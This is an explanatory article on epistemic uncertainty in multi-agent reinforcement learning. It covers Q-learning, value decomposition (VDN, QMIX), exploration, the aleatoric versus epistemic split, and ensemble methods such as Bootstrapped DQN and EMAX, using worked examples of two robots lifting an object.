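# Epistemic Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Its Use in Safe Exploration

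## Background: reinforcement learning with one agent and with several

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as robots in a warehouse, cars at a junction or units in a video game, learn at once in a shared environment. Every agent acts on estimates of what its actions are worth, and early on those estimates are based on very little data. Researchers call the resulting uncertainty epistemic, meaning that more relevant data would reduce it. An agent that can measure this uncertainty can use it to decide what to try next and, where some mistakes cause damage, what to avoid until it knows more.

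### One agent

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes the environment's state, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, and one run from start to finish is an episode. The aim is to maximize the expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 0 makes the agent favor immediate rewards. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the process ends after any given step. For example, γ = 0.95 can model a rover whose battery has a 5% chance of failing after each move.

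A rover has to get back to base. It can go straight down a steep slope, with equal chances of reaching the base (reward 10) and being wrecked (reward −10). Or it can take a longer route past two sites, where it loses a point at each site and risks getting stuck. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted total reward from taking that action there and following a given policy afterwards. At the start, the slope has a Q-value of 0, and the longer route has a Q-value of 4.1 if the rover stays on it. An agent with correct Q-values for the best policy can choose the action with the highest Q-value in each state without further planning.

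The rover does not know these probabilities, so it has to estimate Q-values from what happens to it. The classic method is Q-learning. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent makes this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The first two terms in the bracket add up to a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action according to the current estimates. The whole bracket is the gap between that target and the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of the gap the update closes. Suppose α = 0.1 and all estimates start at 0. One lucky run down the slope raises the slope's estimate to 1, so the slope looks better than the untried long way, although it is about four points worse. A wreck on the next attempt lowers the estimate to −0.1. With a single agent, the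 estimates eventually converge to the true values if the agent observes the full state, keeps trying every action and gradually lowers the learning rate, as Amato notes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

A table with one entry per state and action soon becomes too large. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that outputs the estimates. It trains on past steps stored in a replay buffer. Its training targets come from an older copy of the network, called the target network, so that they don't shift at every update.

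### Several agents

A Markov game extends the model to several agents, each with its own set of actions and its own reward. The next state and each agent's reward depend on the current state and the joint action, which is the combination of actions the agents choose at that step. The agents' interests may coincide, conflict or do some of both. For example, drivers at a junction all want to avoid a collision, but each wants to get through first.

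Much of the research concerns cooperative agents that each see only part of the world, a setting formally called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). All agents receive one shared reward, and each chooses its actions based on its own history hᵢ, the record of its past actions and observations. In the worst case, the computation needed to find the best set of policies grows doubly exponentially, whereas for one agent that sees the full state it grows only polynomially.

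*Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues, 2023) describes two agents on a grid who can pick up a heavy object only if both stand next to it and choose the pick-up action at the same step. In the version of this example used throughout, the agents are robots and the action is called "lift". A joint lift earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. Each robot has six actions, as in a similar foraging task that Albrecht and colleagues use: four moves, lift, and do nothing.

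The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two robots with six actions each have 36 joint actions, while ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰, about 9.8 million. A central learner that stores a Q-value for every joint action therefore soon runs out of memory, and it can control the team only if all agents can report to it at every step. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) found that even with two agents, central learners settled on policies in which one agent did the work and the other idled. Once the first agent has learned something useful, the second agent's exploration mostly interferes with it and lowers the team's reward, so training discourages that exploration.

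Independent Q-learning is the other extreme. Each agent runs the update above on its own actions and observations and treats the other agents as part of the environment. A robot then has six values to estimate per history, however many partners it has. But its partners are learning too, so the correct values can change. Suppose both robots stand beside the object, and consider only the immediate reward. For the first robot, the value of lifting is the probability that the second one lifts at the same step. This is 1/6 while the second robot chooses at random and rises to 0.9 once it lifts nine times out of ten, even though the object has not changed. This change in what one agent experiences, caused by other agents changing their policies, is called non-stationarity. It also makes old data misleading, because a replay buffer full of failed lifts reflects how the partner used to behave.

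As a result, the guarantee that held for the rover no longer applies. According to Amato, it is still not known under what assumptions independent Q-learning converges, or what it converges to. In practice, it often does surprisingly well for such a simple method, but *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) tested it on six combat scenarios in the video game StarCraft II, and it did not learn to beat the enemy consistently in any of them. Sunehag and colleagues cite a failure on a simpler problem, reported by Claus and Boutilier in 1998. Independent learners could not tell a teammate's exploration from randomness in the environment, and they failed on a one-step game with two agents and three actions each.

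### Training together, acting apart

Most current methods combine centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm has access to every agent's observations and actions, and often to the true state. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato remarks that nobody has formally defined the idea, and it is unclear whether some methods qualify. The approach requires a separate training phase, which robots that must learn while working in a real warehouse do not have.

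Within this scheme, value decomposition builds the team's joint Q-value out of one Q-value per agent. Sunehag and colleagues' value decomposition network, VDN, uses a plain sum, where h and a stand for all the histories and all the actions together:

Qₜₒₜ(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Training compares the sum with the shared reward plus the discounted sum at the next step, and adjusts every agent's network to reduce the difference. The sum is largest when each agent maximises its own term, so each can choose its action alone, and ten agents with five actions each need to compare only 50 numbers instead of 9.8 million. However, a single term Qᵢ is only part of a total and need not be an expected return, which matters when interpreting estimates of its uncertainty.

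A sum also cannot represent a reward that the robots receive only if both lift. If the two robots are beside the object and choose actions at random, the sum that best fits the results values a joint lift at 0.31 instead of 1, and a lone lift at 0.14 instead of 0. Lifting together still has the highest value, so the robots would choose correctly here, but in other tasks such errors can lead them to choose the wrong actions.

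QMIX, the method of Rashid and colleagues, loosens the sum into any function that never falls when one agent's value rises:

Qₜₒₜ(h, s, a) ≈ f( Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ) ), with ∂Qₜₒₜ/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

The function f is a small neural network called the mixing network. A second network sets the mixing network's weights, which are never negative, according to the true state s. Because f is monotonic, the agents' individual best choices together still make the best joint choice, and the agents can discard the mixing network after training.

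Rashid and colleagues built a two-step game to show the difference between VDN and QMIX. In the first step, one agent chooses which of two games the pair will play next. The first game always gives a reward of 7. The second gives 8 if both agents choose action B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. VDN and QMIX each trained on 5,000 episodes of entirely random play, enough to see every outcome many times. VDN estimated the best outcome of the second game at 6.51, so it chose the first game and received 7. QMIX estimated it at 8.00 and received 8. VDN adds one term per agent, and no such sum can reproduce the rewards 0, 1, 1 and 8. The closest sum puts the best outcome at 6.5, almost exactly what VDN learned. More episodes would not have helped, so a measure of uncertainty that detects only missing data could easily overlook this kind of error.

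QMIX cannot accurately represent a task in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same step. Adding a penalty of 1 for lifting alone makes the robots' task one of these, because lifting is then the best action if the partner lifts and the worst if it does not. A later method, QPLEX, from 2021, can in principle represent every joint Q-value for which the individual best choices make up the joint best choice, though common implementations that use the state instead of the agents' histories cannot represent all of these. In the September 2026 revision of the text, Amato counts QPLEX among the best-performing methods of its type, while VDN serves mostly as a baseline.

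### Exploration, and how rarely it finds a joint lift

None of these methods can learn the value of a joint lift that has never happened. Every learner must divide its time between exploitation (taking the action that currently looks best) and exploration (trying others in case they turn out better). Under the most common rule, epsilon-greedy, an agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. VDN and QMIX use this rule as standard, with each agent making its random choices independently.

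This works badly for the two robots. Once both are beside the object, they lift together one time in 36 if they choose entirely at random. But exploration is seldom entirely random for long. With ε = 0.1, if both currently rate some other action highest, each robot lifts with probability 0.1 × 1/6, or one in 60, and the two lift together once in 3,600 steps. If the object needed three robots, all three would lift together once in 216,000 steps. The robots also have to reach the object first. If each starts three moves away down a corridor with only one way through, and both choose entirely at random, the chance that they go straight to the object and then lift it is one in 36⁴, or about one in 1.7 million.

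In their survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Hao, Yang and colleagues call epsilon-greedy inefficient in large problems even for a single agent. Sessa, Kamgarpour and Krause, citing Mahajan and colleagues, note in *Efficient Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Optimistic Equilibrium Computation* (2022) that it can provably fail with several agents. It is still used partly because the alternatives are inconsistent. Amato finds that specialised exploration methods do well in some domains but worse than epsilon-greedy in others, and advises trying a standard algorithm first.

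Epsilon-greedy does not track how much the agent knows. Suppose a robot has tried lifting ten times beside a partner that chooses at random. The chance that the partner never lifted at the same time is 16%. If the partner is instead epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 and currently prefers another action, the chance is 85%. With either partner, if their lifts never coincided, the robot's estimate for lifting is 0, the same as its estimate for driving into a wall after a thousand attempts. Q-learning stores only one number for each action, so the stored values do not show that the second estimate rests on far more evidence. This leaves open which estimates an agent should distrust and what it should do about them.

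## Two kinds of uncertainty, and where other agents' behaviour belongs

A learner has to separate two kinds of uncertainty to know which of its estimates to distrust. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more relevant data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in outcomes that remains however much data the learner collects, given the information it conditions on (the inputs to its predictions). *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen et al., 2024) explains that the words literally mean "relating to chance" and "relating to knowledge", respectively. Trying an action again teaches an agent something only if some of its uncertainty is epistemic. When the outcome depends on another agent, it is often unclear how much of the uncertainty is epistemic.

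### Splitting the variance

Suppose a learner has to predict an outcome Y, such as the reward for lifting. It does not know the true model θ that produces the outcome, but it has a probability distribution over the models it considers plausible. The law of total variance splits the variance of its prediction into two terms:

Var(Y) = E_θ[ Var(Y | θ) ] + Var_θ( E[Y | θ] )

The first term, the aleatoric part, is how much the outcome would vary if a given plausible model were true, averaged over all plausible models. The second term, the epistemic part, is how widely the mean outcomes predicted by those models spread. It is zero if all plausible models predict the same mean, however noisy the outcome is.

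Bickford Smith and colleagues define uncertainty as the loss a learner expects when it makes the best prediction its beliefs allow. When the loss is squared error, this definition gives the variance. Other losses give other measures, such as entropy. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) show in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that these measures split in the same way as variance, into average noise within models and disagreement between them.

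In the earlier example of two robots beside an object, counting only the immediate reward, lifting earns the first robot 1 with probability p, the chance that its partner lifts too. The expected reward is therefore p and its variance is p(1 − p). If the robot knows that p is 0.5, the variance is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If the robot instead considers every p between 0 and 1 equally likely, the total variance is still 0.25. The aleatoric part is now the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and the epistemic part is the variance of p, which is 1/12.

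| What the first robot knows about its partner | Total variance | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is exactly 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Every p from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| p is either 0 or 1, with equal chances | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Every p equally likely at first, then ten failed lifts | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.006 |
| Every p equally likely at first, then 1,000 failed lifts | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

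The first three rows have the same Q-value, 0.5, and the same total variance, but they call for different behaviour. In the first row there is nothing to learn, while in the third a single observation resolves the uncertainty.

The last two rows show what ordinary Q-learning leaves out. After n attempts with an unchanging partner, the epistemic part is 1/(n + 3) of the total, so it falls from a third with no data to a thirteenth after ten attempts. *The Silent Scholar Problem* (2025), which is about agents built on language models, uses the variance of this kind of belief directly as its measure of epistemic uncertainty.

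### The split depends on what the estimator conditions on

If the estimator also takes the partner's action as input, both terms vanish once the robot has seen each case, because lifting always earns 1 if the partner lifts and 0 if it does not. Centralised training makes such estimators possible, because the algorithm has access to the joint action. But the robot still has to choose before it can see what its partner does, so p matters again when it chooses, with all the uncertainty in the table.

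Some cases fall in between. Suppose the partner lifts whenever its battery is more than half full, which is true half the time. The partner's behaviour looks like a coin toss to a robot that cannot see the battery, and no amount of data will improve the robot's predictions. If the designer adds the battery reading to the robot's inputs, the partner behaves as before, but the same variance becomes epistemic and disappears once the robot has learned the rule.

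### Three things an agent can be ignorant of

An agent in a multi-agent task may not know the environment's dynamics and rewards, the other agents' policies, or the Q-values that depend on both. For the first robot, the immediate value of lifting is

Q₁(lift) = p R + (1 − p) C

where R is the reward for a joint lift and C the reward for lifting alone. R and C belong to the environment, and p belongs to the partner.

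Different data settle R and p. Suppose C is 0 and the object may be bolted to the floor, so that R is 1 or 0 with equal probability. One joint lift would settle R for good, with any partner. Watching the partner would settle p but reveal nothing about R. When the robot knows p, the epistemic variance of the Q-value is p²/4. This is 0.2 with a partner that lifts nine times out of ten, but 0.00007 with one that lifts once in 60 steps. A robot that looks only at uncertainty in its own Q-value would therefore see almost nothing to learn about lifting beside a reluctant partner, even though it still doesn't know whether the object can move.

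Eriksson and Alibeigi (2022) make a similar distinction in *Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Games for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Policy Uncertainty*. They write that earlier work on risk in games considered the variability of transitions and actions, whereas they study uncertainty about the other players' types, meaning what those players want and which policies are available to them.

A Q-value can also be wrong when the agent has a good model of everything else, because it has not yet worked out the consequences. In *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022) look for such errors by having the agent compare its stored estimate of a state's value with the estimates it gets by simulating one, two or more steps ahead in its learned model. If the estimates differ, the model or the stored value must be wrong. If the model is accurate,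 more computation can correct the value without more data.

Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty as actual error instead of spread in beliefs. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines the epistemic uncertainty of a Q-value as the squared distance between the estimate and the true mean of its training target. If the robot estimates 0.5 and its partner actually lifts nine times out of ten, this squared error is 0.16. The 1/12 in the table is the average squared error over all the values of p that the robot considers possible. So the second term of the variance formula is the squared error a learner should expect given its beliefs, and it can be far too small if those beliefs rest on a false assumption.

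### A partner who is still learning

One such assumption is that p stays the same. Suppose the partner lifts one time in six for 100 steps, and the first robot sees 17 lifts. The partner then learns to lift nine times out of ten, and the robot sees 18 lifts over the next 20 steps. If the robot started with every p equally likely and treats p as constant, it now estimates p at 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.04, almost 15 standard deviations from the true value. The epistemic share of the variance has shrunk with every observation, to less than a hundredth, even though the estimate is now badly wrong. If the robot uses only the last 20 steps, it estimates 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.07, which is about right, but its certainty is always limited to what 20 observations allow.

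Hao and colleagues identify a difficulty specific to multi-agent settings: an agent's measurement of uncertainty is noisy because the agent cannot see the others' policies.

Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, isolate the problem in a game with two coins. At each step the player tosses one of them and wins a dollar on heads. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. At every step there is a 99% chance that a new coin from the bag replaces it without the player seeing. One toss of the second coin reveals which kind it was, but after heads, the chance of heads if the player tosses it again at the next step is only 50.5%.

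The best policy never tosses the second coin and earns 99 cents a step. Thompson sampling, a popular method, draws one plausible version of the world from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true. Here it tosses the second coin at least 49.5% of the time and earns at most 75 cents a step. Liu and colleagues say it does worse because it ignores information durability, their term for how long an observation stays useful for predicting future rewards.

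According to the variance formula, all the uncertainty about the second coin is epistemic, because anyone who knew which coin was in play could predict the toss perfectly. Yet almost none of it is reducible in time to be of use. Applying the law of total variance twice helps to locate the trouble. Let pₜ be the partner's current probability of lifting, and let L stand for how it learns, including its algorithm and starting point. Given the data so far,

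Var(Y) = E[ pₜ(1 − pₜ) ] + E[ Var(pₜ | L) ] + Var( E[pₜ | L] )

The first term is randomness in the partner's actions, and the last is ignorance of how the partner learns. The middle term is uncertainty about where learning has taken the partner by now. Knowing the partner's algorithm does not remove this uncertainty, because the partner learns from partly random experience. Watching the partner reduces it, but it grows again as the partner keeps learning. In the coin game, nearly all the variance is in the middle term. With a partner whose p is unknown but constant, the middle term is zero, and the first and last terms are the familiar 1/6 and 1/12.

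So epistemic uncertainty is reducible only while the data stay relevant. A learning partner is usually a milder case than the second coin, because its policy tends to change gradually and recent data stay partly useful. It is harder in one respect, because the first robot's experiments can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. If the first robot lifts more often, lifting earns more reward for its partner too, and the partner may learn to do it.

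### Noise, ignorance or a third category

Researchers disagree about whether teammates' exploration is a source of aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. *Ensemble-MIX* (Danino and Shimkin, 2025) classifies teammates' random choices, such as those of epsilon-greedy agents, and shifts in their policies as aleatoric. It classifies an incomplete understanding of the other agents' policies as epistemic.

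The first part of this is correct. A robot that knows its epsilon-greedy partner lifts once in 60 steps still cannot predict which step it will be. If the robot treated every surprise as a gap in its knowledge, it would keep trying to learn to predict random choices forever. But it can detect a shift in the partner's policy from data, so the shift is not irreducible noise. When the partner goes from lifting once in 60 steps to nine times in ten, 20 observations are enough to notice. A robot that dismisses the shift as noise may stop trying to lift just when lifting starts to bring reward.

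*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) distinguishes a third category, "algorithmic" uncertainty, which the agent's own computations introduce. One example is a DQN agent's random selection of exploratory actions. The paper considers a single agent, but with two robots the category depends on whose uncertainty is being classified. The first robot cannot see its partner's random draws, so to the first robot they are aleatoric. However, if the designer starts both robots' random number generators from the same seed and gives each robot the other's policy, the first robot can compute its partner's exploratory moves in advance, which removes this uncertainty. The two could even explore lifting at the same step. The third category is therefore useful to team designers because it identifies noise they could remove. They cannot remove an opponent's randomness in this way. *Games of Knightian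 Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) notes that poker players bluff, adding randomness to their own play to increase their opponents' epistemic uncertainty.

Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, tested what an agent gains by distinguishing noise from ignorance. In their version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player's intended move flips with a small probability before it takes effect, so an apparent betrayal may be an accident. One type of learner treats the moves actually made as the state of the game and cannot represent accidents. The other treats its opponent's intention as hidden and estimates its probability from the moves. If the flip rate is 5% and this second learner considers only a single round, it should attribute a betrayal to accident only if it was already more than 95% sure that its opponent intended to cooperate.

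Over 30 runs of 5,000 rounds per condition, the second type did consistently better against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move, although its lead disappeared at a flip rate of 25%. When two learners of this type played each other, they cooperated more than a pair of the simpler type at 5% noise. Between 10% and 15% noise, their mutual cooperation fell to a quarter of rounds, and they scored below the simpler pair. Mahadew and Shock attribute the drop to escalating retaliation, in which one player answers an accidental betrayal with a deliberate one, and the other correctly reads that as hostile. Separating noise from intent worked best when the opponent's policy was fixed, which it is not when every agent is learning.

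### Novelty, risk and partial observability

Three other ideas are easy to confuse with epistemic uncertainty. The first is novelty, which means that an agent has rarely visited a situation. Visit counts are a common stand-in for epistemic uncertainty, and *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes counting as one feasible approximation. Counting works well when the partner's policy doesn't change, as the 1/(n + 3) rule shows. But two epsilon-greedy robots can spend thousands of steps beside the object without ever lifting it together, so the state can have a high visit count while the robots still don't know the value of a joint lift. The count also keeps rising when the partner changes its policy, even though the change makes the robot's knowledge out of date.

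Mistaking noise for novelty causes the opposite error. In the noisy TV problem, a thought experiment, an agent that seeks out whatever it predicts badly gets stuck in front of a television showing random static.

Risk is a wide spread of possible outcomes, and an agent may know that spread exactly. If the rover knows that the steep slope gives 10 or −10 with equal chances, the variance is 100 and none of it is epistemic. A cautious rover has good reason to avoid the slope, and trying it would teach the rover nothing new about the odds. *A unified uncertainty-aware exploration* (2024) argues that an agent should also estimate aleatoric uncertainty, so that it does not explore areas that are merely random. Some authors use "risk" more broadly. Eriksson and Alibeigi, for example, include the danger of being wrong about the other players.

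Partial observability means that the agent cannot see everything relevant about the current state. Suppose someone bolts the object down in half of all episodes and the robots' cameras cannot see the bolts. Training for another million episodes will not help a robot predict whether the next object will move, though tugging on it might. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly treat uncertainty about which environment the agent is in as a kind of aleatoric uncertainty. If the robots instead faced one object throughout, their uncertainty about whether it was bolted down would be epistemic. Similarly, if a robot meets a new partner in every episode, past episodes teach it only what partners are like on average, and it has to learn about the current one while they work together.

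### Disputes over the two-way split

Much recent work questions whether two categories are enough. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers use the two terms for several different things, including how uncertain a prediction is, how much new data would change that uncertainty, how accurate the prediction is and how widely the data scatter. In a 2026 reply summarised by Alamri and colleagues, Sale and co-authors defend the distinction. They argue that what counts as reducible depends on what a given setup allows to change, and that the critics have found flaws in particular formulas rather than in the distinction itself.

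Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that a common definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that vanishes with more training data, contradicts the standard measure of it, the entropy version of the disagreement term. In Young's example, all the training data come from one place, where the outcomes are coin flips. The learner has to predict the outcome in a second place, where a hidden bit that has no effect in the first determines the outcome. The standard measure counts all of the uncertainty about this prediction as epistemic, because knowing the hidden bit would remove it. A single observation from the second place would also remove it, but no amount of data from the first reduces it, so the definition does not hold in general.

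Young proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would reduce. The robots can easily face the third kind. A replay buffer with a million steps but no joint lift contains no information about R, and another million such steps would add none. Defining epistemic uncertainty by "relevant" data avoids the contradiction, but then, as Young points out, whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data the learner can get. An agent that chooses its own actions partly controls which data it gets, but data on a joint lift also depends on its partner.

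Alamri and colleagues say that one should always ask which resource would reduce the uncertainty: more data, more computation or a more flexible model. In one of their experiments, neural networks with only one or two units per hidden layer remained more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, even with 20,000 training examples. Wider networks removed this excess, which someone using the two-way scheme would have mistaken for noise in the data. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds "ontological" uncertainty, which is about whether a model has the right variables and categories. A robot whose model leaves out its partner's battery faces this kind of uncertainty.

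VDN gets the two-step game wrong because its model is not flexible enough. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) counts this kind of bias as part of epistemic uncertainty and argues that the usual estimation methods are incomplete because they miss it. Several VDN networks trained separately on the same random play would probably all arrive at about 6.5 instead of 8, so their close agreement would not reveal the error.

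## Measuring uncertainty by disagreement among Q-value estimates

Researchers often measure the uncertainty of a Q-value by training several estimators of it, called an ensemble, and checking how much their estimates differ. This method needs no explicit probability model of the environment or the other agents, and it works with the neural networks that DQN, VDN and QMIX already use. However, the amount of disagreement depends on how the estimators learn, and a choice that makes training steadier can hide uncertainty about later steps.

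### How an ensemble produces an estimate

The designer makes K copies of the Q-network, usually five or ten, and then does the following:

1. Set each copy's starting weights at random, so that the copies begin by disagreeing about everything.
2. Give each copy its own version of the data by drawing past steps at random with replacement, so that some steps appear several times and others not at all. Statisticians call this the bootstrap.
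3. Train each copy on separately drawn batches from its version of the data.
4. For each action, compute the mean and standard deviation of the K estimates:

Q_mean(h, a) = (1/K) Σₖ Qₖ(h, a)

Q_std(h, a) = √[ (1/K) Σₖ (Qₖ(h, a) − Q_mean(h, a))² ]

Ensemble members come to agree where they have data because each update moves their estimates toward the same target. In a table with a fixed target y, a member that starts at q has the estimate y + (1 − α)ⁿ(q − y) after n Q-learning updates with learning rate α, so the spread among members shrinks to (1 − α)ⁿ of its initial size. With α = 0.1, 35% of the spread remains after ten updates and 0.5% after fifty. An action that the agent never tries keeps all of its initial spread.

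But n is the number of updates, not observations, so replaying a single lift fifty times removes as much of the initial spread as fifty separate lifts would. Fitting each member to its own resample of the data partly corrects this. If five of ten lifts succeeded, the resampled members have a spread of about 0.16, and after 500 successes in 1,000 lifts the spread is 0.016. However, if all ten lifts failed, every resample contains only failures and the spread is zero. If every success rate was considered equally likely at the start, the standard deviation after those ten failures would still be 0.08. In this case, the disagreement among members has to come from their random starting weights.

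Neural networks complicate this, because training on one situation also changes the estimates for others. Filos and colleagues trained a value function and a model of the environment on ten states with known values, then used the model to simulate zero to ten steps ahead, which gave eleven value estimates. The estimates agreed at and around the ten states and differed elsewhere. But networks can also agree where they have no data. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) fitted ten ordinary networks to clusters of points on a curve. The spread of the networks' predictions also collapsed in the gaps between the clusters.

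### From following one estimate to rewarding disagreement

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) brought ensembles into deep Q-learning. To save computation, its K estimators share most of one network and split only near the output, into branches called heads. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random and uses it for the whole episode, taking the actions with the highest Q-values under that head. This approximates Thompson sampling, with the heads representing the agent's beliefs about Q-values.

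Following one head for a whole episode matters when a reward lies many steps away. Osband and colleagues tested this on a chain of states with a small reward near the start and a large one at the far end. They estimated that any method that explores by undirected random moves would need, on average, more than half a million episodes to learn a 30-state chain. Of the methods they tested, only Bootstrapped DQN performed well as the chain grew, while a version that picked a new head at every step did not.

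On 49 Atari video games, a standard benchmark, Bootstrapped DQN with ten heads reached human performance 30% faster on average than DQN, and its final scores were about the same. How much data the heads shared made little difference. Osband and colleagues ended up training all ten heads on all the data, so the diversity came mainly from the random starting weights. They describe these weights as a kind of prior and warn that some problems may need a more deliberate one.

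Chen, Sidor and colleagues (2017), in *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles*, kept the heads but used the spread of their estimates directly to choose actions. The agent takes the action for which the mean estimate plus a multiple of the standard deviation is highest. This sum is an upper confidence bound (UCB), a high but still plausible value for the action. Of the four methods they compared on the same 49 games, this one scored highest in 30. However, they ran only two trials per game, and part of the benefit had little to do with exploration, since an agent that took a majority vote of the heads, with no bonus for uncertainty, also beat both Bootstrapped DQN and an improved version of DQN in most games.

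The robots' task shows how these rules differ. Suppose a robot beside the heavy object can also move on to a lighter one that it can lift alone, worth about 0.5. Its five estimators give these values:

| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.006 |
| Lift | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

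A robot that goes by the mean moves on. So does one that takes a majority vote, because three of the five estimators prefer moving. A robot that follows one estimator at random lifts in two episodes out of five. Under the UCB rule with multiplier β, the robot lifts if

0.38 + 0.2315β > 0.50 + 0.0063β

which holds once β exceeds about 0.53. If both robots have these estimates and each follows its own randomly chosen estimator, they both choose to lift in 16% of episodes. With the UCB rule and β = 1, both lift every time until the estimates change.

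Two later single-agent methods also use the UCB rule but treat the training targets differently. SUNRISE (Lee et al., 2021) trains each member with its own target network and gives less weight to targets on which the ensemble disagrees. *Reducing Variance in Temporal-Difference Value Estimation via Ensemble of Deep Networks* (Liang, Xu et al., 2022) instead trains every member toward a target computed from the ensemble's average. Averaging cancels some of the members' individual errors, so the targets are less noisy.

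### EMAX: an ensemble for every agent

Schäfer and colleagues combined these ideas in EMAX, a method for multiple agents that they first released in 2023 and published in revised form in 2025. EMAX adds an ensemble to an existing method such as independent DQN, VDN or QMIX, and uses the ensemble in three ways.

While exploring, agent i follows the UCB rule on its own history:

aᵢ = argmaxₐ [ Qᵢ,mean(hᵢ, a) + β Qᵢ,std(hᵢ, a) ]

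During training, every member k of agent i's ensemble learns from the same kind of averaged target, which also makes separate target networks unnecessary:

y = rᵢ + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ,mean(hᵢ′, a′)

During evaluation, each agent takes the action that most members of its ensemble rank highest, so one member's mistake doesn't change the agent's action as long as most of the others are right.

EMAX keeps the ensemble members different by using separate networks, random starting weights, resampled data and separate batches. In the experiments, all agents shared one ensemble, with each agent's identity as an extra input, so the number of networks did not grow with the size of the team.

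With independent learners and a shared reward, an agent's values vary whenever any of its teammates coordinate, even if the agent itself plays no part. Schäfer and colleagues therefore also combine EMAX with value decomposition, which is meant to isolate each agent's contribution. In the VDN version, member k of every agent's ensemble goes into one sum, and all K sums learn from the same target:

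Qₜₒₜ,ₖ = Q₁,ₖ(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ,ₖ(hₙ, aₙ)

y = r + γ Σᵢ maxₐ′ Qᵢ,mean(hᵢ′, a′)

The QMIX version replaces the sums with the mixing network. All K members share this network, so the ensemble does not represent uncertainty about how to combine the agents' values.

Value decomposition also makes the spread harder to interpret. Training constrains only the total of the robots' values, so a member can add a constant to the first robot's values and subtract it from the second's without changing its predictions. Suppose these constants vary across the five members with a standard deviation of 0.5, unrelated to the values in the table. The standard deviations become 0.55 for lifting and 0.50 for moving, and the robot now lifts only if β exceeds about 2.4. This change comes only from differences in how the members divide the team's reward between the robots, since their uncertainty about the reward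 itself is the same as before.

#### What the experiments found

Schäfer and colleagues tested EMAX on 21 cooperative tasks in four simulated environments, with five training runs per task and K = 5. In the eight foraging tasks, agents collect food, some of which takes several agents to pick up. Four tasks require every agent to push a boulder in the same direction at the same step. In the six warehouse tasks, robots earn a reward only when they deliver a requested shelf. In the remaining three, agents move around a plane, for example to surround faster prey. The researchers measured training time in a separate speed test on a foraging task.

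| Base method | Increase in final returns with EMAX | Tasks with higher returns, out of 21 | Increase in training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent DQN | 60% | 18 | 97% |
| VDN | 47% | 16 | 97% |
| QMIX | 538% | 20 | 90% |

The figure for QMIX is so large partly because plain QMIX received no reward in several tasks, so even modest success with EMAX is an enormous relative gain. In the warehouse tasks, QMIX failed to learn with or without EMAX, whereas EMAX raised independent DQN's returns by 330% and VDN's by 252%. Independent DQN with EMAX also beat every other method, including IPPO and MAPPO, in four of the six warehouse tasks. IPPO and MAPPO train policies directly and had previously done far better in these tasks than methods based on Q-values. In a boulder task with four agents, only the EMAX versions of VDN and QMIX learned a solution. The gains were smallest in the three tasks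 on a two-dimensional plane, where agents receive frequent rewards and need less exploration.

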